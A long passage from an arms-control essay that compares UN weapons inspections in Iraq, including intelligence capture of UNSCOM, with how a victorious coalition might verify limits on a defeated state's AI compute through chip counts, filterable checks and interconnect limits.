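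Some gaps were troubling in themselves. Iraq said that it had "lost" 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent and that the agent would have decayed by then anyway. Inspectors found a dozen similar shells in 1997 and 1998, and the mustard in them was still 94 to 97 percent pure. In July 1998 they found an Iraqi document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had claimed, so thousands more might have remained in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document back from the chief inspector and kept it. When Ekéus left UNSCOM in 1997, he still believed that Iraq was trying to hold on to biological agents, VX and munitions, as he told Arms Control Today in *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*.

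UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, started its own list of unresolved issues from UNSCOM's 1999 report and a Security Council panel's review of the same year. Outside the inspectorates, people increasingly took "unaccounted for" to mean "still there". UNSCOM could not trace an estimated 520 kilograms of yeast extract, a growth medium, which was enough to produce 26,000 litres of anthrax. In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had had the means to produce more than 25,000 litres and had given no evidence of destroying them.

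Kamel, however, had told Ekéus in 1995 that no biological weapons remained, that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical ones, and that no missiles were left, though Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds. When *Newsweek* published this shortly before the invasion, a CIA spokesman called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", according to Democracy Now!. The inspectors' record supports *Newsweek*'s account. Nobody had relied on Kamel's word, understandably, since he had managed much of the deception and was openly working against Saddam. He also said that Iraq was still hiding two launchers, but this seems to have been mistaken or out of date, because UNSCOM later identified the remains of all ten imported combat launchers.

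The Iraq Survey Group had advantages that no inspectorate has had. It had about 1,500 people, according to the National Security Archive, and worked in an occupied country with most of the surviving leadership in custody. Its work still took from May 2003 to September 2004. Its key findings, published with *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), largely confirmed what Kamel had said. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and there were no credible signs that it had resumed making chemical munitions. Saddam had also ended the nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and had abandoned the biological programme by 1996. The Group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles.

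The Group did find remnants of Iraq's weapons programs. It recovered some bacterial seed stocks that one official had kept, and it found a few old chemical munitions. It also found that the intelligence service had run undeclared laboratories to test poisons, and it thought Iraq could have produced mustard agent in quantity within three to six months. Its search was limited because looters had reached many sites first, the ordinary ammunition stocks were too large to check in full, and detainees facing trial had reason to lie, but no later discovery has overturned its main conclusion.

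The inspectors of 2003 had come closer to the truth than the governments that overruled them. On 7 March, after three months back in Iraq, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no indication of resumed nuclear work, and it cast doubt on the claim that Iraq had wanted imported aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. UNMOVIC had found no stocks of banned chemical or biological weapons, though it did not conclude that there were none. As The Conversation points out, the Survey Group's work later vindicated the inspectors and undermined the intelligence assessments. With more time, the inspectors might have narrowed the gaps further, but they could not have closed all of them, and some of the missing records may never have existed.

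### What gave the violations away

Physical remains were the hardest evidence for Iraq to dispute. UNSCOM's laboratories found breakdown products of nerve agent, including VX, on fragments of warheads that Iraq had destroyed in secret and said had never held any chemical agent. The location of the debris also did not fit Iraq's claim to have destroyed fifteen biological warheads all at once. But inspectors could not account for about 500 aerial bombs because the way Iraq had blown them up left the remains too damaged to count, and they could not reliably measure the volume of liquid agent poured away years earlier.

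Inspectors usually needed documents to establish quantities. The best evidence of this kind came from sources with no stake in Iraq's account, such as the Soviet data on missiles. Iraq's own files were valuable because a large programme cannot run without orders, inventories and receipts, and an official ordered to destroy them may not find every copy. Searching for them could be dangerous. In 1996 the inspector Cornelius Wolterbeek entered a collapsed bunker at the Muthanna chemical complex, and the interviewer Krasno (2001) describes what he retrieved as a turning point in finding documents on VX. Documents could also be forged. The IAEA showed Kamel a supposed Iraqi nuclear document that had arrived by fax, and both sides agreed that it was a forgery.

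People who knew the whole programme did the most damage to cover stories. The Control Commission paid for enormous numbers of denunciations, yet it was politicians who exposed Germany's work in the Soviet Union. Iraq opened archives that four years of inspections had not, because it feared General Kamel's testimony. But a regime can deter others from following such an example. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and his own clan killed him within days.

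Foreign governments helped by supplying aerial surveillance and trade information, although in 1999 several had still not answered UNSCOM's questions about what their companies had sold. Their intelligence was often wrong, but the inspectors could check it against what they saw on the ground. UNSCOM's ties to intelligence services later helped discredit the commission.

Nearly all of this took time. Excavation of the missile engines began only in 1996, and the contradictions in the launcher story emerged over five years of repeated questioning. The inspectors' presence also changed what Iraq did. Kamel told them that they were "very effective in Iraq" and that biological weapons were destroyed after they arrived.

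An AI programme would probably leave some of these traces. If inspectors can count chips at all, manufacturers' sales records could provide a starting figure, as the Soviet missile data did. A large training run also produces building contracts, electricity bills and the logs engineers use to find faults, though staff could wipe the logs more easily than Iraq could dispose of crates of paper. A senior researcher who defected might frighten a government into confessing, as Kamel did. Physical remains would be much scarcer. The chips would show that a country could have trained a forbidden model, but if the storage has been properly erased, there may be no physical evidence that it did, comparable to the traces of VX in the warheads. Long experience on site might also help less, because a developer with a friendly host abroad could send a finished model there in hours, whereas the German army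 needed years to establish itself at Kazan.

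## Intelligence capture: when inspectors also serve as spies

UNSCOM made some of its best discoveries with information that governments had gathered for their own reasons, and this dependence gave Iraq its most damaging argument against the commission. Intelligence capture happens when a state's spies turn an inspectorate to their own purposes. Giving inspectors information, such as which building to search, is not in itself capture, because it serves their mandate. The Security Council had required all member states to help UNSCOM, and the Soviet missile data, for instance, was used only to count missiles. Inspectors also learn secrets by accident. Anyone who searches an army base for banned weapons will notice how well guarded it is. This becomes capture when a government steers inspectors towards such secrets or collects what they learned for another use.

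In practice, the difference between inspection and intelligence capture depends on who decides what to collect, who receives the information and what they do with it. The inspected state can rarely see any of this, so it may suspect capture where there is none. The head of the inspectorate may not see it either.

### Why UNSCOM needed national intelligence

The UN had no intelligence service. *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (The Washington Post, 1992) reported that by June 1992 the inspectors were running short of the leads their successes had depended on, such as defectors' tips and satellite photographs. American U-2 spy planes photographed Iraq for UNSCOM, but the UN employed nobody trained to interpret the film. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined UNSCOM in September 1991 to help set up an intelligence office, called the Information Assessment Unit. In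 an interview for the American television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (Frontline), he said that only governments had photo interpreters, so UNSCOM borrowed them.

Ritter says he found American help with the film inadequate, and that Ekeus let him take it to Israeli interpreters, with written permission from Washington each time. This cooperation began in July 1995, and Ritter thinks UNSCOM would have run out of information by the end of that year without it. UNSCOM had good reason to keep the arrangement quiet, since Iraq regarded Israel as an enemy.

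Keiger (2006), in *Limiting arms, enforcing limits*, finds that the Control Commission, like UNSCOM, lacked adequate intelligence of its own. This made it easier for Germany and Iraq to defy inspections and to challenge the inspectors' impartiality. Borrowing intelligence helped UNSCOM deal with defiance but made its impartiality easier to challenge.

### The eavesdropping

In the mid-1990s UNSCOM learned that the Iraqi units hiding weapons also protected Saddam, and that they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for hidden weapons would also hear about his security. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, sent to a mailing list of campaigners against sanctions, reproduces a *Washington Post* article of 8 January 1999 by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman. The article draws on American and UN officials to describe what followed.

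In 1995 Ritter proposed that Israel supply commercial radio scanners and recorders, and Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried them around Iraq, recorded the coded traffic of Saddam's security services and presidential office, and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. Some of the messages warned weapons sites that inspectors were on their way. The translations came back too late to help with those visits, but UNSCOM learned from them how Iraq hid things. At this stage UNSCOM was collecting intelligence for its own mandate. Ekeus says he told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that the work might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

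In March 1998 the United States took over the operation, with American officials saying Iraqis might harm inspectors caught with the portable equipment. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, replaced that equipment with automatic receivers that relayed the traffic to its headquarters in Maryland. Only two people at UNSCOM received the material Washington considered relevant: Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus in 1997, and his American deputy, Duelfer. Washington kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise Saddam's government. The NSA supplied only partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied complete ones. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at the raw material.

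The Clinton administration confirmed that it had intercepted the security services' communications, and said that UNSCOM had asked for the help. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials described any other intelligence as a by-product of the inspectors' mission and denied a joint effort to overthrow Saddam. Officials also told the *Post* that the material they kept had been of little value against him. Even if all this is true, one member state's agency was deciding what the UN's chief inspector could read from an operation set up to help his inspectors.

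A more serious report followed on 2 March. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to Baghdad. The *Post*, citing unnamed American officials, reported that the technicians had hidden antennas in it to intercept microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that, unlike the radio operation, this one was unknown to UNSCOM and unrelated to banned weapons. It would therefore be a clear case of intelligence capture. Butler, Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing about it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been left uninformed, but insisted that everything the United States did was meant to support it.

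### Ritter's account and the replies

Ritter had resigned on 26 August 1998, before any of this became public. In his letter, quoted in The Irish Times' *Weapons inspector says resignation due to US, UN failure to stand up*, he complained that the Security Council and the United States would not enforce the inspectors' right of access. Ritter wanted more confrontation with Iraq. Within four days, Iraq wrote to the Council that his departure confirmed American control of UNSCOM's schedule and methods.

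In 1999 Ritter made the graver allegation that nine covert CIA operatives had taken part in a June 1996 inspection of sites belonging to the Special Republican Guard, the elite force that protected Saddam. He said the United States was promoting a coup at the time of the inspection that relied on units of the same force. An Iraqi told Ritter that someone was using the inspectors to support the coup, and Ritter denied it. He acknowledges having no direct evidence that the operatives did anything except help with the inspection.

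Ritter also says that he once found what looked like American intelligence collection under UNSCOM's cover. When he raised it with Duelfer, by his account, Duelfer advised him to stop digging or risk trouble with the FBI. Ritter put his concerns in a memo to Duelfer but did not tell Ekeus because, he said, he was "American, above all else". Ritter had his own quarrel with Washington, since the FBI was investigating his dealings with Israel, and Butler accused him of describing meetings that never took place. But his admission that he did not tell Ekeus reflects badly on him, which makes it more believable. It suggests that even an inspector who objected to intelligence capture might put his own government first.

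In *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, an interview with Scoblic (1999), Butler said he had approved some technical help from intelligence agencies and refused other offers, and that UNSCOM relied on such help less in 1998 than before. He knew that some of his staff were leaking reports to their home governments, and said he was not talking about Americans. He dismissed the idea that Washington had co-opted him, but conceded that someone might have added an extra circuit to UNSCOM's equipment without his knowledge. Ekeus went further in 2002, accusing the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspection teams, including to track Saddam's movements, according to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*.

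The scandal made it harder for UNSCOM to return to Iraq, which had already stopped inspections in August 1998 and barred routine monitoring in October. According to a press report archived by Global Policy Forum, the American and British air strikes of December 1998 hit the Special Security Organization, which UNSCOM had been investigating, and the home of the official who ran Iraq's concealment effort. Early press reports, citing sources in Annan's office, alleged that information gained through UNSCOM had helped to choose targets. Nobody has proved this, and the United States had other sources, but the choice of targets made the allegation easy to believe.

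UNSCOM was in political trouble even without the spying reports. Russia, France and China wanted to lift the sanctions. Ritter traces the start of UNSCOM's collapse to a March 1997 speech by Secretary of State Madeleine Albright. By his account, she said that sanctions would stay until Saddam was gone, whatever Iraq did about its weapons. If Iraqi leaders took this literally, they had little reason to cooperate even with inspectors they trusted. The spying reports gave UNSCOM's opponents a further reason to abolish it. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended employing inspectors directly wherever possible, which UNMOVIC later did. Hatt, the former British commissioner, also advises inspectorates to pay their own intelligence analysts, but he expects them to keep at least informal links with their old agencies.

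### Why proof of compliance exposes weakness

Even if the inspectors had not been spying, Iraq could not have shown them that it had no weapons without also showing them how it protected its leader. In September 1997, by Ritter's account, a biologist on the inspection staff seized briefcases from two Special Security Organization officers and found papers about a germ that Iraq had once used in weapons. Inspectors drove that night towards the organisation's offices, which stood among Saddam's palaces, and guards stopped them at gunpoint. The inspectors had good reason to go there, but any government would have guarded the place.

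In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this difficulty is the main obstacle to arms control. In their mathematical model, one state may arm in secret, and another monitors it and detects secret arming in a given period with probability τ. Giving inspectors more access raises τ. A deal requires τ to be above some minimum, since otherwise the first state would gain by cheating. This minimum is higher if that state could arm quickly or if the new weapons would greatly change the balance of power.

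Access also reveals information that would help the monitoring state in a war, such as the location and quality of the other state's forces. This sets a maximum on τ, above which the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the deal. The inspected state foresees this and refuses that much access, so a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, there would be no maximum, and the model implies that the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

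The trade-off is worse when other secrets are "colocated" with the thing inspectors must check, as they were in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to exploit them to overthrow Saddam, not because it was hiding weapons. This explanation fits the later 1990s well, when Iraq had little left to hide and Washington was openly hostile, but it fits the first four years of inspections less well, since Iraq was then concealing an entire biological weapons programme. Fear of spying and the wish to keep weapons would have led to much the same obstruction, so the inspectors could not easily tell which was the cause.

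Their basic model has only one inspected state, but they get similar results when both sides inspect each other. The trade-off therefore exists either way, though it is probably harder to manage when inspection is one-sided. Under reciprocal verification, a state that catches an inspector spying can restrict the other side's inspectors in return, which gives both sides a reason to behave. Iraq was not inspecting anyone, so its only defence was to obstruct UNSCOM, which looked like guilt and could bring air strikes. Coercion can force a state to accept more access than it considers safe, but the state can still warn its sites, move its files and delay inspectors at the gate. The coalition may then have extensive rights on paper but little assurance. Iran raised a similar fear in 2026, when it claimed that inspection data could guide strikes.

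### What inspectors could take from an AI programme

An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, whereas inspectors in Iraq could not leave with a missile. Radio intercepts also lose much of their value within weeks, but a stolen training method could remain useful to the coalition's own laboratories for years.

Daley lists many other things a monitor might learn, even under his reciprocal scheme, while checking only the size of a training run. The same data centre can serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Records of chip use could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do secret work. Even a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The coalition could store this data and analyse it years later with better AI, so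 the inspected state would have to guess what future systems might infer from it.

Monitoring equipment could also be used for spying. One method that Baker and colleagues describe uses network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips and check it against what the owner declared. This data can include pieces of the model being trained. Baker and colleagues specify that both sides should vet the devices, but a victor might not let the loser take its equipment apart. In that case, the loser would be in the position Iraq was allegedly in, with a foreign device on its premises that might be secretly collecting intelligence while monitoring compliance.

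Iraq mainly feared spying by foreign governments, but a country with advanced AI would also fear spying by the coalition's companies, which might be the only employers of people qualified to inspect a large training run. An inspector who later returned to a competing laboratory could use what he had learned even if he had stolen no files.

Daley argues that these fears reinforce one another. A state worried about what inspectors might infer gives them less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Better analysis can remove some of that doubt, but it also lets inspectors infer more from the same data, so the state becomes more cautious. Critics at home point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter checks. A better monitoring system can therefore make agreement harder. In an imposed regime, the coalition could break this cycle by force, but only while it was willing to keep using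 force.

### Checks that release only an answer

In August 2026, Daley proposed a remedy he calls filterability. A filterable check gives the inspector the answer to the compliance question, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit, and keeps everything else separate. It also lets the inspected state verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Under his proposal, a technical body would state in advance what each method could reveal beyond the answer, test how much leaks when inspectors ask repeatedly or combine the answers with other data, and limit how long inspectors keep anything.

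One way to do this is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. A data centre's owner could in principle prove that a run stayed below the limit without disclosing the code, data or weights. Daley notes that a well-designed protocol can limit what the exchange reveals, under stated assumptions. Scale makes this difficult, because the check should take far less work than the computation it covers, and a large training run is enormous. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) addresses the combination of speed and secrecy in checking AI outputs. It cites earlier research that found limits on how quickly anyone can check some kinds of computation, even when nothing has to stay secret.

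Another way is to do the checking inside sealed hardware, which processes data that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Companies already sell such services, including Microsoft's confidential version of its AI cloud. OpenAI has a related system that automatically reviews private conversations and releases only predefined safety signals, according to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026). The paper warns that such outputs still carry information about the user and may reveal more than intended. Restricted output is therefore practical in ordinary commerce, but a customer who distrusts a cloud company can switch providers, whereas an inspected state would have to trust hardware that its former enemies might have designed.

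Baker and colleagues also suggest small clusters of chips that both sides physically guard. Inspectors would rerun part of a declared computation there, and only the result would leave the building. This seems the easiest of the three approaches to explain to a suspicious government, since it relies partly on locks and guards. Inspectors would still need a way to catch code or data that the owner has designed to fool a partial rerun, which the researchers list as an open problem.

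There is little evidence that any of this would work between hostile states. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but he says that filterability against a state adversary remains a conjecture. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the hardware-based methods until research makes substantial progress.

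Filterable checks also leave out the most contentious part of an inspector's job, which is searching undeclared sites. Ekeus told Scoblic and Rice (2000), in *Shifting Priorities*, that routine monitoring of known Iraqi sites caused relatively few complaints, while searches of places Iraq had not declared led to the confrontations. A filter can protect the secrets of a declared data centre, but not those of an undeclared building, because inspectors have to look inside to learn whether it holds chips.

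### Would a victor accept limits on itself?

A coalition that had just won a war would have reasons to refuse filters. It could insist on full access, its intelligence services would want whatever the inspectors saw, and its companies might profit from that information. Filters would also make inspectors less sure of their findings, at least until the methods were better tested. The American record in Iraq is discouraging, because when the United States took over the eavesdropping, it shared less of the resulting intelligence with UNSCOM than Israel had. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI.

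Yet the coalition would also have reasons to accept limits. By the administration's own account, the intelligence it kept from the Iraqi intercepts was worth little, while the revelations helped to discredit the best source of information about Iraq's weapons. If the United States, Britain and France inspected a defeated country's laboratories together, none of them would want another to take the weights home secretly, and a filter would protect them from each other as well as protecting the inspected state. And if the coalition believed that a model was dangerous, it should not want more copies in circulation.

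An intelligence agency would benefit from a hidden device immediately, while any harm to the inspectorate would come years later, if the secret came out. A general promise of restraint would do little to change these incentives. The coalition would need to commit itself before the inspections began, for instance by letting the inspected state examine the equipment, having engineers from countries outside the coalition certify it, and barring inspectors from returning to rival laboratories for some years. It would probably agree to this only if it expected to need the inspected state's cooperation for a long time.

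## Is AI harder to inspect from one side than weapons were?

A coalition that restrained its own spies would still need inspectors who could recognise a violation. UNSCOM's inspectors could recognise a missile, but for four years they could not prove that Iraq had built a factory in the desert to make biological weapons. A more decisive victory would not have made it easier to tell a fermenter meant for weapons from a civilian one. How well imposed inspections work therefore depends partly on the technology, and analysts disagree sharply about how hard AI is to inspect.

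### Silos and fermenters

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute such differences to how distinguishable a technology's military uses are from its civilian ones and how integrated the technology is. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper on the civilian and military uses of AI, summarises their reasoning. When the uses are hard to tell apart, outsiders need more information to judge what a state is doing. When a technology is highly integrated, inspections are more likely to reveal military weaknesses unrelated to the agreement. Technologies with both properties are the hardest to monitor.

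Daley takes two cases from their work. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and shows up in satellite photographs. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit silo-based missiles and checked compliance mainly by satellite. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection regime, though Daley says ordinary politics is also part of the reason.

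A technology can move along the scale. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its satellites and its missiles. Once it had moved the missiles into silos, American analysts could easily tell the two programmes apart. Instruments can also distinguish weapons that look alike. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside, although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has relied on such physical measurements, which trained experts can check independently, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will do harm.

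Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why states fail to reach agreements. A defeated state has little choice about agreeing, so integration would not stop an imposed regime from starting, but it would cause problems later, when officials obstruct inspectors to protect unrelated secrets or inspectors shut down something that civilians rely on. Poor distinguishability would be a problem from the first day, because inspectors who entered a building by force still could not tell apart two activities that look identical.

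### Where an AI programme falls

Hickey looks for differences between military and civilian AI at each stage of a model's life and finds few. The computing power that runs a climate model can also run military simulations, a model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help medics sort casualties on a battlefield, and a customer-service model could analyse intelligence. Of the inputs to a model, he considers computing power the most promising for telling the two apart.

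His question is whether a use is civilian or military, but a coalition could choose a rule that is easier to verify. If it banned military AI, its inspectors would have to judge the purpose of every model they found. If it capped the size of training runs, they would only need to measure how much computation had taken place, because a very large run would be forbidden whether it served a hospital or an army. Daley calls a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event because it requires chips, power and coordination. He considers frontier compute easier to hide than a silo but harder to hide than a fermenter.

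The table below rates the parts of an AI programme on both scales. The ratings are inferences, since no inspector has tried any of this in a hostile country.

| Part of the programme | Can an outsider tell forbidden from permitted use? | How widely do civilians depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip factories | Mostly, since they are few and hard to hide | Widely, for phones and computers |
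| Data centres with AI chips | Easy to find, but hard to see what they are doing | Widely |
| A very large training run | Fairly easily, if the rule is about size | Hardly at all, since few companies attempt one |
| Small research experiments | Almost never | Widely |
| Algorithms and training data | Rarely, even after reading them | Widely |
| A stored copy of the weights | Only if someone finds the file | Varies with the model |
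| A finished model in use | Rarely, since one model can do both | Very widely |
| Researchers | Partly, from their skills and employers | Moderately |

The very large training run is the only entry that does reasonably well on both scales. Everything before it (ideas, data, small experiments) and everything after it (the weights and their use) looks more like the fermenter. A regime that inspected only large runs would therefore check one narrow stage, and would depend on nobody being able to get around it.

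### The case that AI cannot be counted

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. One model can do a lawyer's paperwork, write scam emails and help design proteins on the same day, and an inspector taking stock would see no difference. States compete over GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the time they run), model weights, engineers and electricity, and they argue that none of these are "amenable to inspections or ceilings". According to a note at the end, the AI model Claude wrote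 most of that part of the article, using ideas from a conversation with one of them.

They also object that democracies obey treaties while authoritarian governments cheat, citing Germany's violations after 1919, which the victors knew about and did not punish. This objection applies more to reciprocal agreements than to imposed ones, because a coalition that imposes terms has made no promises that its own laws would oblige it to keep. But the German example also counts against imposed regimes, because the victors lost the will to act.

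Their claim about counting is too broad. A chip cannot run for more than twenty-four hours a day, so an inspector who knows how many chips a state has also knows the most GPU-hours it can use. Electricity is among the easiest things to meter. They also want the United States to deny its rivals advanced chips, which itself depends on knowing where chips go. They admit that this is difficult, citing three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

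Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the opposing case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that outsiders can detect large clusters of chips and suppliers can withhold them, which is why most proposals start with chips. They add that processing power is easy to measure, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can easily share them.

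Engineers fall somewhere in between. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that the people capable of advancing frontier AI plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He lists 28 ways to check that researchers have stopped, including rewarding whistleblowers and stationing auditors inside AI companies, as the United States has stationed inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. An American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, which is far more generous than the Control Commission's 2.5 percent of the value of hidden arms.

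Scher expects that making such research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate also depends on governments wanting to enforce the law. In an imposed regime, the inspected state would have to prosecute people for work that much of its government might privately support. German courts in the 1920s and 1930s instead imprisoned a man for exposing violations.

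Dodge and Hochberg are therefore right about weights and the uses of a model, but wrong about the quantity of computation. The two camps disagree less about the technology than about what a rule would have to forbid. Counting chips helps a great deal if the danger comes mainly from new and larger models, but much less if it comes from what people do with existing ones.

### What inspectors could use, and whose help they would need

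*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 possible measures by technological readiness. A "high" grade means there is no technological hurdle, "medium" means that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means that not even a working prototype exists. Fifteen measures get a high grade, including tracing chip sales, inspecting data centres, shutting down chip factories and protecting whistleblowers. All the measures that rely on controls built into the chips get a low grade. A high grade doesn't mean that a measure works well. Espionage also gets one, yet intelligence on Iraq was badly wrong.

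Baker and colleagues sort verification methods into six "layers". Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. They describe only national intelligence as something a state might do without the other side's participation.

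The next table combines the two studies. The last column is partly inference, because both studies had negotiated agreements mainly in mind.

| Method | Readiness | What the inspected state has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through manufacturers' sales records | Ready | Nothing, if the manufacturers are abroad |
| National intelligence, satellite images | Ready | Nothing |
| Whistleblowers | Ready | Nothing formally, but it can frighten people into silence |
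| Visiting data centres and counting chips | Ready | Entry to every site |
| Interviewing staff | Ready | Access to people who feel free to talk |
| Power sensors, with partial reruns of declared work | Unsolved problems | Installation, and records of what ran |
| Taps on the network between chips | Unsolved problems | Installation, and for the strongest versions new hardware |
| Security features inside chips | Unsolved problems | Possibly replacing chips, and trusting their maker |

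Coercion would help with some of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Much of the unfinished research aims to let one state check another without learning its secrets. A victor who did not care about protecting the loser's secrets could put its own engineers in the control room to read the code and the logs, although the loser would then have good reason to suspect the victor of spying.

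Coercion helps much less when verification depends on honest records or on signals the operator can disguise. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says an inspector walking through a data centre would find "no physical traces" that separate permitted from prohibited computation. Machines do give off signals while they run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using power use, network traffic and similar data has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, in tests where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise training, or published the false-alarm rate for detection by power use alone.

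False alarms would matter a great deal in a defeated country. If one of 200 monitored data centres were in violation and inspectors wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, they would accuse about ten innocent operators for every guilty one. Each accusation could lead to a raid on a company that runs hospital software.

A cruder method, limiting the connections between groups of chips, might suit a victor better. Training a large model requires very fast connections because the chips constantly exchange corrections to the model. Answering users' questions mostly involves passing text in and out, which needs very little capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests dividing a data centre into small groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between them. The groups could still serve hospitals and schools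 but could not work together efficiently on a large training run.

Inspectors would need to examine and guard the wiring but not read any code, so they would learn few secrets. The approach also needs only small changes to existing technology. Its weakness is that it depends on how training works today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that training needs much more capacity than answering questions "using the algorithms of 2025". Researchers are working on ways to train models over slow connections, and Scher suggests banning that research because it could undermine verification.

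### Fifty thousand missing chips

How much any of this matters depends on what inspectors fail to find. Suppose a defeated state had a million AI chips when the fighting ended, and inspectors could account for 95 percent of them. That leaves 50,000 missing. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, a one followed by fifteen zeros, and that together they run at 40 percent of full speed, since chips in a large training run often wait for data. The missing chips could then perform:

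50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second

A training run of 10^26 operations would take them:

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days

The assumed speed is roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a standard unit, in 16-bit arithmetic. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, also assumes 40 percent use, but it assumes the H100 runs twice as fast in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that developers of the largest models probably use now. At that speed, the run would take about 29 days. The post also estimates that 200,000 H100s draw 300 megawatts, so 50,000 would draw about 75 megawatts, close to the 70 implied by 1.4 kilowatts per chip. That is about the average electricity use of 60,000 American homes.

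Other chips would need more power. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s on 170 megawatts. At that ratio, the missing chips would draw about 105 megawatts.

A training run of 10^26 operations was once exceptional. Epoch AI lists Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above that size, and estimates that Grok 4 used about five times as much. Training compute for the leading language models has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020. The forum estimates put the largest models of 2026 at around 10^27, and *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* gives 1.3 × 10^27 for a model that is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. The missing chips would need about two years for a run of that size, or one year in 8-bit arithmetic, and by then the coalition's own models would probably be well ahead.

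With this gap, the inspected state could not keep up with the frontier, but it could secretly train a model on the scale of early 2025, and could use better methods than anyone had then. The coalition could tolerate the gap if it worries about being overtaken, but not if it worries that a model of that size could help someone build a biological weapon.

The number of chips matters more than the percentage. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. The imaginary state therefore has less computing power than a single American site. A 5 percent gap in the estimated world stock of 20.2 million frontier chips would be about a million chips. If each matched an H100, they could complete the largest training run of 2026 in a little over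 five weeks.

UNSCOM accounted for all but two of the 819 missiles Iraq had imported, which is far better than 95 percent. If inspectors did as well with chips, about 2,500 would be missing, and those chips would need more than three years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. But UNSCOM needed over six years and the supplier's records to achieve this, and it did worse with the missiles Iraq built itself. A country that designs and makes its own AI chips, as China increasingly does, would present the same problem on a much larger scale.

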